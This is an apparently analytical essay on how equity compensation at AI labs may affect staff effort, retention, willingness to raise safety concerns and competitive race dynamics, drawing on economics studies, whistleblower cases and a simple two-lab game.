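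Optimists may work harder too. *Employee Stock Options* (Chen, 2025), a review for a Swedish government agency, describes an experiment by Hales and colleagues in which people chose between a fixed wage and pay that depended on a share price. Optimistic people chose the share-based pay more often, and those who chose it did better on difficult tasks. A lab could therefore attract faster workers by offering equity, even if the equity didn't motivate anyone after they joined.

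Equity's effect on who joins a lab may matter more to the public than its effect on how hard staff work. A lab that pays mostly in stock is less attractive to people who think AI companies are overvalued or who expect governments to slow them down, so the people who join may be more willing to hurry. But someone can be optimistic about the shares and worried about safety, as Amodei is. Anthropic's interview question about its stock falling to zero is one way to screen out people who are mainly interested in the money. Cutting equity now would change the mix of staff only slowly, because existing staff have already joined.

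### When one person can move the price

Oyer and Schaefer allow that options can still work as incentives if employees can greatly change the company's value with little effort and the company can't easily see whether they have done so. Few jobs are like this, but a risk evaluator's may be. Risk evaluators are employees whose findings can delay or stop the training or release of a model. They decide how hard to look for one more fault, and nobody may ever know if they stop early. If looking further led to a delay that cut the share price by 5%, an evaluator with $6 million of stock would avoid a $300,000 loss by stopping. That is more than 2,600 times what they would gain by working 10% harder.

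Senior staff have larger stakes and more control over the schedule. In Oyer and Schaefer's survey, senior managers received about eight times as many shares as middle managers, and the top executives of some larger companies received far more. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 1.8% of the company. If skipping a week of tests raised the company's value by 0.5%, each founder would gain about $100 million. The objection that an employee's share is too small to influence their behavior doesn't apply to the founders, though extra money may matter little to people who are already so rich.

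Colleagues can also put pressure on each other. Chen's review covers a study by Hochberg and Lindsey of large listed American companies between 1997 and 2004. After companies adopted broad option plans, their profits as a percentage of assets rose by an average of 2.6 points relative to their industry. Because successful companies might grant more options, the researchers used differences in what other local employers were paying to separate cause from effect. The gains were greater at small and fast-growing companies, where the researchers suggest staff can more easily watch one another.

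The rest of the evidence in Chen's review is mixed. Kim and Ouimet found gains from employee share plans only at companies outside the largest quarter by headcount. Aboody and colleagues found no significant improvement in performance at companies that had reset the exercise prices of options after their shares fell. AI labs have small teams, and everyone at a lab depends on the same share price. A 5% fall would cost Anthropic's employees about $12 billion in total, so a team that held up a launch could become unpopular. That pressure could affect the pace of work even though each employee's own stake is tiny.

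### Work that a lab can measure

Equity is only one of the rewards that staff can earn. Managers also award promotions, bonuses and further grants, and they can base them on an individual's results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain what goes wrong when an employer can measure only some parts of a job.

Suppose a researcher spends t₁ hours improving benchmark scores and t₂ hours looking for dangerous behavior. The lab pays a₁ for each hour's worth of progress on the scores and a₂ for each hour's worth of safety work. The researcher chooses the hours that maximize

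a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂),

where C is the cost of the effort to the researcher, which depends only on the total hours. With a fixed salary, a₁ and a₂ are both zero. The researcher has no financial reason to prefer either task and can divide the time as the lab asks. Now suppose the lab adds a bonus of $100 for an hour's worth of progress on the benchmarks but can't measure the safety work well enough to reward it. A researcher who cares only about money will spend every hour on benchmarks. Even a $1 bonus would have this effect, because the safety work pays nothing and is just as tiring. This is why employers sometimes do better to pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of part of the job and staff respond strongly to bonuses.

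Real researchers are less extreme. Many care about safety, and most would get bored working on benchmarks all day. Some safety work also makes a model easier to sell, for instance by stopping it from inventing facts. The bonus would do the most harm to work that customers don't notice, such as searching for a rare failure that could kill people. The results of that work are harder to see than a launch date or a benchmark score, because when a model doesn't cause a disaster, nobody can tell whether the tests prevented one.

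Investors can see launches, revenue and rankings, but they rarely learn that a lab skipped a test. A manager with a large stake therefore has a reason to reward work that investors can see. Ittner and colleagues surveyed 217 technology companies in 1999 and 2000 about why they granted options. The companies ranked keeping staff first and rewarding project milestones and company goals second. If a lab gives researchers another grant after each successful launch, the grant works like a launch bonus. Someone reviewing a lab's pay should therefore look at how managers choose who gets promotions and new grants, as well as at the contracts.

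Economists widely accept the theory, but how much it matters at AI labs is unclear. Finding out would require data on how researchers divide their time before and after their lab changes what it rewards. A lab could collect this data on its own staff fairly easily.

### How long equity keeps people

The evidence that unvested equity keeps people is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them work faster. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) studied 723 American companies that suddenly let their executives' options vest early. The companies did this before a new accounting rule took effect, which let them avoid counting old unvested options as an expense. Chief executives' options vested 19 months sooner on average, and those who left could keep an extra $0.8 million of options, about as much as they usually received in equity each year.

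Companies that chose to do this might have differed from others in ways that also affected departures, so the researchers used the rule's staggered deadlines. Companies whose financial year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those whose year ended between January and May had until 2006. The companies had set their financial years long before the rule, and the two groups had previously had similar departure rates. Departures rose first among companies that acted in 2005 and a year later among those that acted in 2006.

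A typical increase (one standard deviation) in the share of options that vested early raised the rate at which chief executives left voluntarily from 5% to 21.2%. Turnover in a wider group of top executives rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. When one of these chief executives announced they were leaving, the company's shares fell 1.5% relative to the market over three days, an average loss of $29 million.

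Lab researchers often have far more than $0.8 million in unvested shares, which might give them an even stronger reason to stay. But a rival that wants a researcher badly enough can replace the lost shares, as some of the offers in 2025 probably did. Researchers who are already rich may also care less about losing them.

Ordinary employees respond to equity too, but mostly by staying longer. *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) found that after a large grant of options to ordinary staff, annual departures fell by about 2% of the workforce for three years. If a fifth of the staff normally leave each year and half of them hold options, that means about a fifth fewer departures among the option holders. The effect appeared only when the stock market had done well since the grant, which suggests that people stayed because their options were valuable. In the fourth year,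 when most of the options had probably vested, 87% of the reduction disappeared.

Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, used records of individual employees and found that option holders were 88% to 239% more likely to quit shortly after a vesting date, and that the options had delayed their departure by three to five months. The effect was larger when the options were worth more and appeared only among people who left by choice. The employees were ordinary staff, so the results probably apply better to AI researchers than studies of executives do, though few of these employees can have had as much at stake as AI researchers.

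Keeping staff a few months longer can matter a lot to a lab. If 100 researchers each stay four extra months, the lab gains 33 years of work, at a time when a six-week delay to a training run makes the news. Keeping staff also protects projects that only a few people understand. Hoffmann and Vladimirov (2025) point out in *Worker Runs* that when hard-to-replace staff leave, the company's prospects get worse, which can lead others to leave as well. Unvested equity helps prevent this because when people who leave forfeit their shares, those who stay own a larger part of the company.

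Companies seem to use equity to keep staff from leaving for competitors. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) reports that companies in Florida, Michigan and Texas responded by granting more options to ordinary staff when those states dropped a legal doctrine that had restricted job moves, especially if the companies had competitors nearby. The doctrine had let courts stop people from joining a competitor if they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. AI labs have many of their offices within a few miles of each other in San Francisco.

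The effect of keeping researchers on the pace of AI as a whole is less clear. If a researcher would otherwise have moved to another frontier lab, keeping them speeds up one lab and slows down the other. It may even slow the field, because people who change jobs take ideas with them. Equity adds more to the overall pace when it keeps people who would have retired, gone back to a university or left AI altogether. At Anthropic, the number of such people could rise as the lock-up ends and newly rich staff can sell their shares.

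Equity also keeps safety researchers. A lab that loses them may test its models less thoroughly, and their replacements may know less about how the models fail. But a researcher who has come to think the lab is reckless may stay and help it for another year because leaving would cost $2 million. How much the public gains from keeping such a person depends on how much they can change at the lab.

### What executives do when their shares vest

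An employee who can sell shares next month has a reason to care about next month's price. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, tested whether chief executives act on this incentive. They used the amount of stock due to vest in each quarter, which companies had mostly decided years earlier. The timing of executives' sales would not have settled the question, because someone who expects bad news may both sell shares and cut spending. Their data covered 26,724 quarters of individual chief executives' pay.

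Companies increased their spending on research, buildings and equipment less when more equity was due to vest. A typical rise in vesting equity (one standard deviation) went with a drop in investment growth of 0.2% of assets a year, or 11% of the average investment rate. That was $1.8 million a year for the median company. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic profit forecasts in those quarters, and chief executives tended to sell shares soon afterward.

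Boards might have timed the vesting for quarters when they expected fewer good projects. The result held when the researchers counted only grants that were at least two years old, and few boards could predict a particular quarter that far ahead. Or the executives might have been cutting waste. Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in other costs or in sales growth, which makes a general efficiency drive less likely. But Edmans (2019) acknowledges in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is hard to show that such cuts reduce a company's long-term value.

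*Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (Ladika and Sautner, 2020) used the same staggered deadlines and found a similar pattern among the 723 companies that let options vest early. Investment fell by $14 million at the median company. Profits rose soon afterward, and share prices rose briefly. Over the next year, chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they got.

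These results only partly support the critics of equity pay. They suggest that executives will sacrifice distant benefits to raise the share price before they sell. Safety testing has distant benefits, but so does research on more powerful models, and these executives did cut research. An AI executive who wanted a higher share price this quarter might rush out a finished model but spend less on the next one. Investors in AI companies may also reward heavy spending on research, which would give the executive a reason to increase it.

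The findings apply best to chief executives and others who control budgets or release dates. Most researchers control neither, and many receive their shares in small regular installments, so no single date matters much to them. The end of a lock-up matters more because it lets thousands of people sell at once. At Anthropic, staff can sell another large part of their stock from the second full trading day after the 2026 results. A board member worried about short-term pressure could check whether managers have moved any launches to before that date or delayed any tests until after it.

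### Bankers before the 2008 crisis

Bankers are the best-known example of highly paid people taking risks that hurt the public. After the financial crisis, some commentators argued that pay couldn't have caused the risk-taking because bank executives had lost fortunes themselves. The chairman of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, held 10.8 million shares that had been worth $931 million at their peak.

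Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman received from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and the banks' collapse in 2008. The Bear Stearns team received about $1.4 billion and the Lehman team about $1 billion, compared with holdings worth about $800 million and $600 million at the start of 2000. The executives would have made much more if the banks had survived, but they kept all their earlier bonuses and still came out far ahead, while people who had held the shares throughout lost most of their money.

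Bebchuk and colleagues conclude that the executives had a reason to pursue short-term results even if this made a later disaster more likely. They don't claim to have shown that this is why the banks took the risks. The executives still held a lot of stock when the banks collapsed, so they evidently didn't expect it.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) compared 95 banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held stock and options worth more than eight times their annual pay. Banks whose chief executives had more money tied to the share price did worse in the crisis. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure was associated with stock returns 9.6 percentage points lower. Banks that relied more on options or cash bonuses did no worse than others. Chief executives didn't sell their shares ahead of the crisis, and they suffered large losses.

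Fahlenbrach and Stulz think these executives most likely took risks they believed shareholders would welcome, and were wrong. Their figures can't prove that large stakes caused the risk-taking, because confident people may both keep more of their shares and run riskier banks.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether executives sold before the crash because they cover different periods. Fahlenbrach and Stulz looked for unusual selling in 2007 and 2008, while Bebchuk and colleagues counted everything from 2000 onward. An executive could have sold shares steadily for years, kept a large stake and still lost money on that stake in the crash. Lab staff could end up in the same position. The OpenAI employees who sold stock in the 2025 tender offer will keep that money whatever the company does next, and many of them still own a lot of its stock.

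Both studies count against the hope that people with large stakes will avoid disasters because they have so much to lose. That hope depends on their seeing the danger, and the bankers mostly didn't. Lab leaders may be more likely to see it, since many of them talk openly about catastrophic risks. Banks also borrow far more than most companies, so a fairly small mistake can destroy them, while an AI lab could survive quite a serious one. Its leaders would then have a chance to learn from the mistake, but they would also lose little from a near miss.

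Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no link between a bank's performance in the crisis and the incentives of its four highest-paid executives below the chief executive, who had far more authority than a typical AI researcher. But a risk evaluator at a lab may be able to hold up a release, whereas a bank doesn't usually need a junior employee's test results to make a loan.

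## Does equity make staff quieter or less alert to risk?

A risk evaluator who finds a serious fault in a model may keep quiet because a delay would cost them money. Or the money may influence how they read the test results, so that they sincerely think the fault is minor. The two cases look identical from outside because nobody raises an alarm. Promising staff that they can keep their shares if they object might help in the first case, but not in the second, because the evaluator sees no reason to object.

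A small error of judgment can change a decision. In the earlier example, an employee with $6 million of stock would gain from a delay only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points. Suppose an impartial estimate of the reduction is 3 points. The employee should then support the delay, even on purely selfish grounds. But if owning the stock leads them to underestimate the reduction by a fifth, they will estimate it at 2.4 points and oppose the delay.

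### Option grants at companies that misreported their accounts

Most of the evidence on silence comes from studies of accounting fraud. False accounts usually inflate the share price, so employees with options gain until someone finds out. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies that misreport give ordinary staff more options, and whether those staff are then less likely to report the fraud.

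They collected 784 shareholder lawsuits, filed between 1996 and 2011, that accused 663 American companies of misreporting. Columbia Business School (2016) explains that the comparison group was every other company in a large database of executive pay. Posner (2016), who summarized the results on a law firm's blog, gives these averages:

| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of the company's stock |
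|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it came to light | 1.67% |
| Companies that nobody accused | 1.62% |
| During misreporting that an employee reported | 1.37% |
| During misreporting that no employee reported | 2.44% |

The accused companies granted about 15% more options once the misreporting began and cut their grants by a third after it came out. Grants were 78% larger at companies where no employee blew the whistle than at those where one did. Staff at the companies without a whistleblower also held more options in total, covering 6.14% of the company's stock compared with 3.47% at the others.

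This is consistent with companies using options to keep staff quiet, but it has other possible explanations. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Sloan, 2016) calls the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. A company that is short of cash may pay staff in options and falsify its accounts to hide the shortage. Or false accounts may push up the share price, which makes options a cheap way to pay people. In both cases, options and fraud would appear together even if no manager had thought about whistleblowers. Granting options to many employees would also be an expensive way to keep a few accountants quiet, since most of the recipients presumably knew nothing about the fraud.

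Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, studied a related question: how staff equity relates to the ways companies make their profits look better, such as producing more goods than they can sell, which lowers the recorded cost of each one. In 9,508 annual observations of companies from 2004 to 2016, they found that companies did this more when ordinary staff held more stock options. Neither of Sloan's two explanations, shortage of cash and overvalued shares, accounted for the link. It was stronger at companies with fewer employees and weaker at those whose boards were more independent. AI labs have few employees for their value, so the finding is a reason to take the problem seriously there. But it concerns what companies do to their results, and is little evidence of whether employees who notice will speak up.

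The whistleblowing comparison also depends on fairly few cases. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, notes that whistleblowers targeted only about 10% of the companies, which would be around 66. The study included only companies that had been sued. If options kept employees at some companies so quiet that the fraud never came out, the study would have missed those companies, and the true effect could be larger than its estimate.

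Call and colleagues counted only reports to regulators or the media. An employee who owns stock may well want managers to hear about a problem early, while it is still cheap to fix, but dread a newspaper finding out. Equity could therefore make staff more willing to warn their managers and less willing to warn anyone else. That might be fine for an ordinary product fault, but it would be bad if the managers already knew about the danger and had decided to go ahead.

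### When the shares vest

Two experiments suggest that vesting dates matter, though not in a simple way. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people whether they would report a fraud at an imaginary employer. They varied whether the person's options were close to vesting and whether the share price was above the exercise price. Among people whose options were about to vest, those with valuable options were more willing to report than those with worthless ones. The researchers suggest that people with something to lose want to stop the damage quickly. But half of the participants who held options said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud, which suggests a less admirable explanation.

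In an unpublished draft study, among people whose options would vest much later, those with valuable options were less willing to report fraud. A new hire at a successful lab is in this position, with years of valuable equity still to vest. The study asked about an imaginary fraud, and saying one would report fraud is much easier than reporting it.

*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared restricted stock with stock that managers could sell freely. Managers with restricted stock could be more likely to report when there was a large reward for reporting, but could be less likely to report without one. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous usually has no reward to claim, so the finding for managers without a large reward probably describes AI labs better.

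Money may also change what kind of decision people think they are making. In an experiment that NC State (2015) describes, people who had been offered money to report a fraud became more likely to report it when the offer rose. A later offer had no such effect on people who had at first been offered nothing. Taylor, one of the researchers, concluded that the first offer had turned a potentially altruistic decision into an economic one. Checking a share price every morning could likewise lead staff to see such decisions as economic, although the experiment didn't test that.

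### Sincerely seeing less danger

An AI risk is more often a matter of opinion than accounting fraud, which is illegal and usually recognizable to an employee who sees it. Two competent evaluators can look at the same strange behavior and disagree about whether it will matter in a stronger model, so wishful thinking can easily influence their judgment.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on self-serving bias, the tendency to judge as fair or true whatever suits one's own interests. Pairs of people negotiated over a real case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same file, then privately predicted what the judge would award, with a small bonus for getting close. People playing the motorcyclist predicted about $14,500 more on average than those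 playing the driver.

In another version, some pairs found out which side they were on only after reading the file. Their predictions differed by about $6,900, compared with $18,600 for pairs who had known from the start. Only 6% failed to settle, compared with 28%. Most of the bias apparently arose while people were reading, because they gave more weight to the evidence that helped their side. Babcock and Loewenstein found a similar pattern in real pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side compared local salaries with those in the districts that suited its argument.

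Telling people about the bias didn't reduce it, though they readily believed that their opponent would be biased. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated did help. Only 4% of pairs who did this failed to settle, compared with 35% of those who didn't.

Auditors are closer to risk evaluators, because they check a company's work while the company pays them. Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that auditors seldom decide to be corrupt, but that they see their client's choices in a favorable light and each small concession makes the next one easier. In later experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, people who estimated a company's value leaned toward the side they were working for. Their private estimates leaned the same way, even though they had a clear financial reason to be accurate,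 which suggests that they believed their biased estimates.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the people being advised worse off. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when the other person knew about their incentive. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase. So a model's safety report may not protect its readers just by disclosing that the evaluators own shares.

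These experiments lasted about an hour, and the bonuses for accuracy were small. Lab employees have a much stronger reason to be accurate, since a mistake could kill them. They also work for years among colleagues who mostly own the same stock, and they may never find out whether a worrying result was a sign of danger, whereas auditors sometimes see a client go bankrupt. It's hard to say which of these differences matters most, and none of the experiments used AI researchers.

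Lab staff might worry less than outsiders for reasons other than equity. Optimists are more likely to join labs, and staff know things about the models that outsiders don't. Outside critics can have interests too, because a campaigner's salary may depend on AI seeming dangerous. A lab could test for bias more directly by giving the same results to evaluators at several companies and telling only half of the evaluators whose model produced them. It could then compare how serious each group thought the faults were. If people rate a fault as less serious when they know it came from their own company's model, general optimism about AI can't be the reason.

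### How bias could silence someone generous

Concern for other people is by far the strongest reason to object. In the earlier calculation, objecting cost the employee $37.50 for each life saved on average. Bias in judging the risk would have to be enormous to change that decision. If the employee thought the delay would do only half as much good, most generous people would still pay the resulting $75 per life.

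Bias is much more dangerous if it persuades an employee that a delay would do no good. Someone who believes that a less careful rival would take the lead may think that objecting makes the world less safe, and then they won't object, however willing they are to give up money for the public good. The argument is hard to resist partly because it may be right. Accepting it also lets employees keep their shares, their jobs and their self-respect, so anyone who finds it convincing has good reason to check it with extra care.

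### OpenAI's exit papers

Former employees have no unvested equity left to lose, so they should be freer to speak than current ones, but until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreement also threatened the vested equity they had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said she had seen the agreement and that it banned former staff from criticizing OpenAI for life and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

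The company could also decide who took part in its tender offers. That is a serious threat to staff at a private company, because shares they aren't allowed to sell are worth little in practice.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, even though he expected to lose his vested equity as a result. According to the New York Times, that equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. He could not have known that his refusal would attract much attention.

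After Piper's report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then released most former staff from their promises not to criticize it, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

OpenAI's threat could have done harm even though the company never carried it out. If everybody signs and stays quiet, the company has no reason to take back anyone's equity, so a provision that worked perfectly would never be enforced. Because the number of times a company has enforced a clause may reveal very little about the clause's effect, someone reviewing a lab's contracts should ask how many people signed and what they thought would happen if they didn't.

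In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI, usually called "Right to Warn". OnLabor, a blog about labor law, describes Kokotajlo as one of them. The group asked AI companies not to enforce any agreement that stopped people from criticizing them over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts.

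The letter came out within weeks of OpenAI's reversal, which fits the idea that the papers had kept people quiet. But publicity about the papers also gave former staff a new reason to be angry, which could also explain the timing. Every signatory who still worked at OpenAI withheld their name, but they had jobs to lose as well as unvested equity.

### Jacob Coxon and the two months

Most people who resign over safety have already earned a good deal of equity. Mills points out that the researchers who had previously left over safety, particularly those from Google, had worked for years and their stock had presumably vested. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Mills that employees there had to stay six months before any stock vested, so he received none.

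The value of the shares he would have received by staying two more months is not public. With the $4 million four-year grant from the earlier example, an employee who stayed six months would have received $500,000, and one who left after four would have received nothing. Someone who cared mainly about money would have waited. Someone who cared about safety but saw no urgency would also have waited, since he could have made the same announcement in November and received the shares.

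Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His post had more than 115 million views within days. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A researcher with $20 million of vested stock could not have made that argument. Giving up the equity probably made his warning more believable, and he may have known it would.

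He still owned equity in OpenAI, but a wish to profit from damaging a competitor isn't a very convincing explanation for his warnings, because they were about AI companies in general and could have scared investors away from all of them. More importantly, the financial security of his OpenAI shares may have made it easier to give up his Anthropic shares. Owning OpenAI shares evidently hadn't stopped him from thinking that AI was dangerous.

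Coxon said he had not known Anthropic to compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His case therefore has more to do with judgment than with deciding whether to report a definite wrong, which is the choice an employee faces in the accounting frauds. He described what sometimes seemed to him "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Such reasoning could stop a well-meaning employee from objecting, although one man's impression can't show that equity was behind it.

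### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

If equity is the main reason staff stay quiet, people at Google DeepMind should find it easier to speak up than people at OpenAI or Anthropic, because less of their wealth is tied to AI. In November 2026, some DeepMind staff complained that they couldn't speak up, and they gave a reason unrelated to shares.

Some contracts in the London office forbade employees to criticize Google even after they left. The Washington Post read one of these contracts and interviewed two current employees. Both insisted on anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clauses, which some compared to George Orwell's *1984*. Google has not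 disclosed how many people the lifetime ban covers.

The dispute arose from the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She left in October over Google's military contracts. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) contrasts her with researchers who quit because they feared AI might turn against humanity. But in her resignation letter she also called racing to deploy AI agents in the present world "a terrible idea", so she objected to how fast AI is being developed as well as to its military uses.

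Liguori first tried to change things from inside Google. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, recounts that a senior manager refused to let her raise the company's cloud contract with Israel at a team meeting. She then posted news articles about it in internal channels, and she said the company deleted any that contained the word "genocide". She and more than 600 colleagues also petitioned Google's chief executive, without success, not to work with the Pentagon. She told Breese that she had always been ready to be fired, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different".

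Being fired costs an employee a salary and some shares, but an employee who loses a lawsuit against one of the world's richest companies could owe more than they have ever earned. Even a small chance of such a bill is enough to deter people who care only about themselves. A 1% chance of a $1 million legal bill costs $10,000 on average, which is more than the $9,000 that the selfish employee in the earlier example should risk.

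Google told its UK staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who had left. It removed the lifetime ban from new contracts but left the old ones unchanged. Staff wanted the clause removed from those too, because an executive could later decide to enforce it. "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," an employee said in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest whatever a contract says, but a researcher would need a lawyer to know which disclosures are protected.

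Removing these clauses would be easier than changing how a lab pays people. To find out why a lab's staff are quiet, it is probably better to read the employment and exit agreements before the equity plan.

### The people nobody hears from

Kokotajlo, Coxon and Liguori all spoke out when they could have lost a lot by doing so, so money and contracts don't silence everybody. We can't tell from these cases how many people they do silence, because people who stay quiet don't make the news.

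Counting the employees who publicly criticize their labs doesn't show whether equity keeps staff quiet unless we also know how many worried employees had small stakes and how many had large ones. Suppose ten employees with small stakes and ten with large stakes have spoken out. If 100 worried employees had small stakes and 1,000 had large ones, then 10% of the first group spoke out but only 1% of the second. An anonymous survey by somebody the staff trust could find out how many are worried in each group if it also asked roughly how much unvested equity each person had.

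Even a difference that large might not be due to equity. People with large stakes have often been at the company longer and have more friends there. They are also more likely to be managers, who can raise a problem privately and expect an answer. Some will have stayed because they think the company is doing well on safety, so they have no concerns to raise.

Fear of losing a job may keep staff quiet at least as much as their shares do. Shivaram Rajgopal, who co-wrote the study of option grants, blamed fear for employees' silence at Wells Fargo, where a scandal involved 5,300 employees, according to Columbia Business School. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a researcher who becomes known as a critic could run out of places to work. A researcher whose visa depends on the lab might have to leave the country after losing the job. Changing the equity plan would not help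 either of them much.

People also worry about what others will think of them. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment in which employees could report a manager who broke the law at the public's expense. Financial rewards made employees more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives. Knowing that other people would judge them encouraged reporting when those people understood the harm and discouraged it when they didn't. An AI researcher who warns about a risk that outsiders find far-fetched may lose friends at work without gaining much respect elsewhere.

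Money can also make it easier to speak up. A researcher who has sold $3 million of stock could spend $200,000 a year for 15 years without working. They can afford a lawyer and don't need their next employer to like them. Their unvested equity still gives them a reason to stay and keep quiet, so the same pay package can both encourage and discourage speaking up. Which effect is stronger may change over time, because a new hire has little money to fall back on and nearly all of the grant still to earn, while someone who joined five years ago may already be rich and have little left to vest.

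Researchers could measure the effect by tracking when staff publicly criticize their labs. If unvested equity keeps people quiet, criticism should become more common after large vesting dates, much as resignations do in the study by Gong, Zhang and Zhou. If having cash matters more because it gives people freedom to speak, criticism should rise after tender offers and at the end of lock-ups. If people mainly fear for their careers or friendships, none of these dates should make much difference. The months after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, when staff can sell much more of their stock, will be a chance to look for such changes. An alarming incident in the same month could also prompt criticism, so a fair test would compare colleagues who hear the same news but whose shares vest on different dates.

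## How competition between labs strengthens the pull towards speed

A lab might hurry even if all its staff spoke up, if its leaders expected a less careful rival to win. This reason to hurry would exist even if everyone at the lab earned a fixed salary, but owning shares makes it stronger. A game with invented numbers shows how.

### Two labs and one prize

Suppose two labs are each trying to build AGI first. Each can go fast, or go slow and leave time for testing. Let V now be what a person at one of the labs gains if that lab wins. For an employee, V is roughly how much more their shares would be worth if the lab won than if it lost.

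If both labs choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it has an 80% chance. The probability of a catastrophe, which would destroy the prize, is 5% if both labs are slow, 15% if one is fast and 25% if both are.

The expected prize is V multiplied by the chance of winning and by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If only one lab goes fast, its expected prize is 0.8 × 0.85 × V, or 0.68V.

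| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Own lab goes slow | 0.475V | 0.17V |
| Own lab goes fast | 0.68V | 0.375V |

Going fast is better for each lab whatever its rival does. It yields 0.68V instead of 0.475V if the rival goes slow, and 0.375V instead of 0.17V if the rival goes fast. Both labs therefore go fast and get 0.375V each, although they would get 0.475V each if both went slow. This prisoner's dilemma raises the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 25%.

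A pension fund with equal stakes in both labs would have no reason to want a race. One of the labs always wins, so the fund would expect 0.95V if both went slow and only 0.75V if both went fast.

Let L be the value of everything besides the prize that a person would lose in a catastrophe, including their life. Whichever speed the rival chooses, going fast raises the expected prize by 0.205V and the chance of losing L by 10 percentage points. An employee should therefore want their lab to slow down only if 0.1L exceeds 0.205V, that is, if L exceeds 2.05V.

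With L at $12 million, the value of a life in the earlier calculations, a staff member would want the lab to go slow against a fast rival only if V were below about $5.9 million. A researcher with $2 million to gain from winning would therefore favor going slow, while a colleague with $20 million to gain would want the lab to race. Larger equity stakes make restraint harder, although L probably rises with wealth too, which partly offsets this. For a founder who would gain $10 billion from winning to favor going slow, L would have to exceed $20.5 billion.

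For some values of L, both labs race even though they expect a loss. If L is 1.8V, each lab expects to lose 0.075V when both race and to gain 0.385V when both go slow. Neither slows down alone, because a slow lab with a fast rival expects to lose 0.1V.

### What happens with more labs

Later work on AI races usually starts from a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each firm in the model has a level of capability and decides how much speed to give up for safety. The chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. A firm that cuts its safety work is more likely to win, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs.

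The model also includes "enmity", which is how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A firm with a lot of enmity sees little difference between the two, so it has little reason to be careful. Equity can give employees a similar financial incentive. If their shares would be nearly worthless after a rival's victory, a disaster could hardly reduce their value further.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they race for it anyway. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it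 had dropped out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The two-lab game gives the same result when L is 1.8V.

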